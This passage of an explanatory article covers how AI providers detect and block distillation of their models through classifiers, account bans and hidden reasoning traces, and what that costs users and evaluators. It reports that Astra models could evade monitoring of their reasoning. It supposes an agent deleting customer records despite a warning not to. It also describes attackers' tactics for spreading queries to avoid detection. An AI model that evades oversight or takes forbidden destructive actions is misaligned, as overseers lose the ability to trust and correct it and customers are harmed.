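The extra flags might still have an innocent cause. A popular app that puts the same unusual instruction into every request could set off the classifier thousands of times. The provider therefore needs other evidence that the accounts are connected and that whoever runs them is hiding the connection. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic found identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which suggested that someone was spreading the work over many accounts to avoid detection.

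Banning attackers avoids the main weakness of altered traces, which is that the provider can't control what an attacker does with them, and a cheap model can often clean them. A ban reduces how many outputs the attacker collects, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developers can obtain. Bans can also be useful without detection catching nearly every query, which is necessary when a provider alters traces only for suspicious users. They leave the text unchanged for everyone else.

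Attackers can also adapt to account bans. Anthropic described one network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced any it lost, and mixed copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A ban that takes two hours is faster than that, but providers haven't published an estimate of how many such accounts they miss. The number of bans can't be used to estimate this, because it rises both when detection improves and when more people attack.

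Detection probably works best against large campaigns, because collecting millions of exchanges leaves a pattern. An attacker who wants only 10,000 traces could spread the requests over 4,000 accounts, with an average of 2.5 successful requests each. Even smaller sets can be useful: Muennighoff and colleagues trained a strong student model on only 1,000 well-chosen examples. A careful attacker who needs a small set of difficult examples may be the hardest to catch.

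Anthropic warns that copiers can turn to less protected models, in which case a single company's defences may achieve little. Anthropic and OpenAI both share information about attacks with other providers for this reason. A 90% fall at Anthropic could mean a much smaller fall in distillation overall.

### What honest users lose

Customers pay for hidden reasoning and can see how many tokens it used, but they can't check whether the model worked on the problem, repeated the same steps or misread the instructions at the start.

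This matters most for agents, models that take actions on a user's behalf. Suppose a company asks an agent to free up disk space, and it deletes a folder of customer records. The log shows the deletion, but the trace might also show the reason for it. The company should label its folders better if the agent mistook the folder for a duplicate, but should stop using the agent if it noticed the warning not to touch the records and deleted them anyway. A summary of the trace may leave out the reason.

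O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, makes this objection from a user's point of view. O'Shei accepts that traces aren't always reliable but argues that they are often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and that seeing them can let users stop it before it does something destructive. Young's results with open models support part of this argument, since acknowledgments of planted hints appeared far more often in the reasoning than in the visible answers.

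OpenAI also relies on traces. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), it considers a trace a potentially richer signal for monitoring than a model's actions and final outputs alone, and calls preserving its ability to monitor traces "a core goal" of its research. The company can therefore watch for dangerous behaviour even where its customers can't. But it doesn't know each customer's rules, so it would see nothing alarming in an agent approving a refund above a shop's limit.

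Even full traces wouldn't reveal every failure to customers. OpenAI found that its Astra models could evade monitoring of their reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. A customer who relied on traces alone could therefore miss deliberate deception, though most failures that customers need to debug are ordinary mistakes.

The newer protections also create problems for developers. Developers often shorten long conversations to save money, for example by replacing old messages with a summary or trimming a tool's output. With OpenAI's newer models, this discards the reasoning that came after the edited part. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and can make the answer worse. OpenAI recommends that developers only add to the history, or shorten it with OpenAI's own compression tool, which keeps the later reasoning. Anthropic also acknowledges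 that some developers have had to change their software.

Classifiers sometimes block honest requests. Anthropic puts its rate of false alarms below 0.1%. At that rate, a customer who sends 100,000 requests a month would have up to about 100 wrongly blocked, and would still pay for them. If the false alarms cluster in certain kinds of work, such as asking for detailed explanations, a few customers will have many more. OpenAI's November document includes no comparable rate, as 日本時事新聞 points out. A classifier that blocked every request would score 0%, so readers can't tell how much inconvenience came with the fall from 54.0% to 0.2%.

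Bans on whole groups of accounts carry a similar risk. They also cut off people who bought access from a reseller and may have had nothing to do with the copying.

OpenAI also tightened its rules on 20 November. Customers may not use its models or their outputs to create training data, grade answers or select data for a competing model, even on someone else's behalf. Companies that resell direct access to its models need approval first, but those that only build the models into their own apps do not.

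Providers bear some of the cost themselves. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away copiers who were paying for trillions of tokens. It argues that providers usually have an incentive not to block copiers, because defences are expensive and copiers are paying customers. The lost revenue makes it less likely that the protections are just for show, though a company may willingly give up some sales to avoid helping a competitor.

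Anthropic and OpenAI justify these burdens on users mainly on safety grounds. A copied model may have the original's skill at finding software flaws or assisting with biological research but lack the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic adds that copying lets foreign companies undermine the purpose of American controls on chip exports. The safety argument is clear for exploit-writing, but it is harder to see what harm would follow if an accountant could read how a model reconciled two spreadsheets. However, OpenAI believes that full traces even from authorised work could teach a student model skills that carry over to other tasks, and a provider can't easily tell ordinary customers from those trying to copy its model.

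### Access for outside evaluators

Providers can show some people more of a model's reasoning than others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists an outside evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, of how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. Summaries would be a poor basis for judging this, so the institute presumably saw more than customers do. A few evaluators reading traces under agreed conditions pose little risk of distillation, which usually requires thousands of examples and a way to export them.

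That arrangement lets OpenAI decide who can see the hidden traces. A hospital's auditor or a university researcher normally sees only what any other customer sees, and can't use the trace to check a provider's account of why its model failed. OpenAI's new rules may make independent study harder still, because they explicitly prohibit attempts to extract protected reasoning. Work like that of Javaheri and colleagues, who compared summaries with the hidden traces of commercial models, would seem to need the company's permission. Yet without hidden traces, outsiders can't measure how much a summary leaves out or how much protection it provides.
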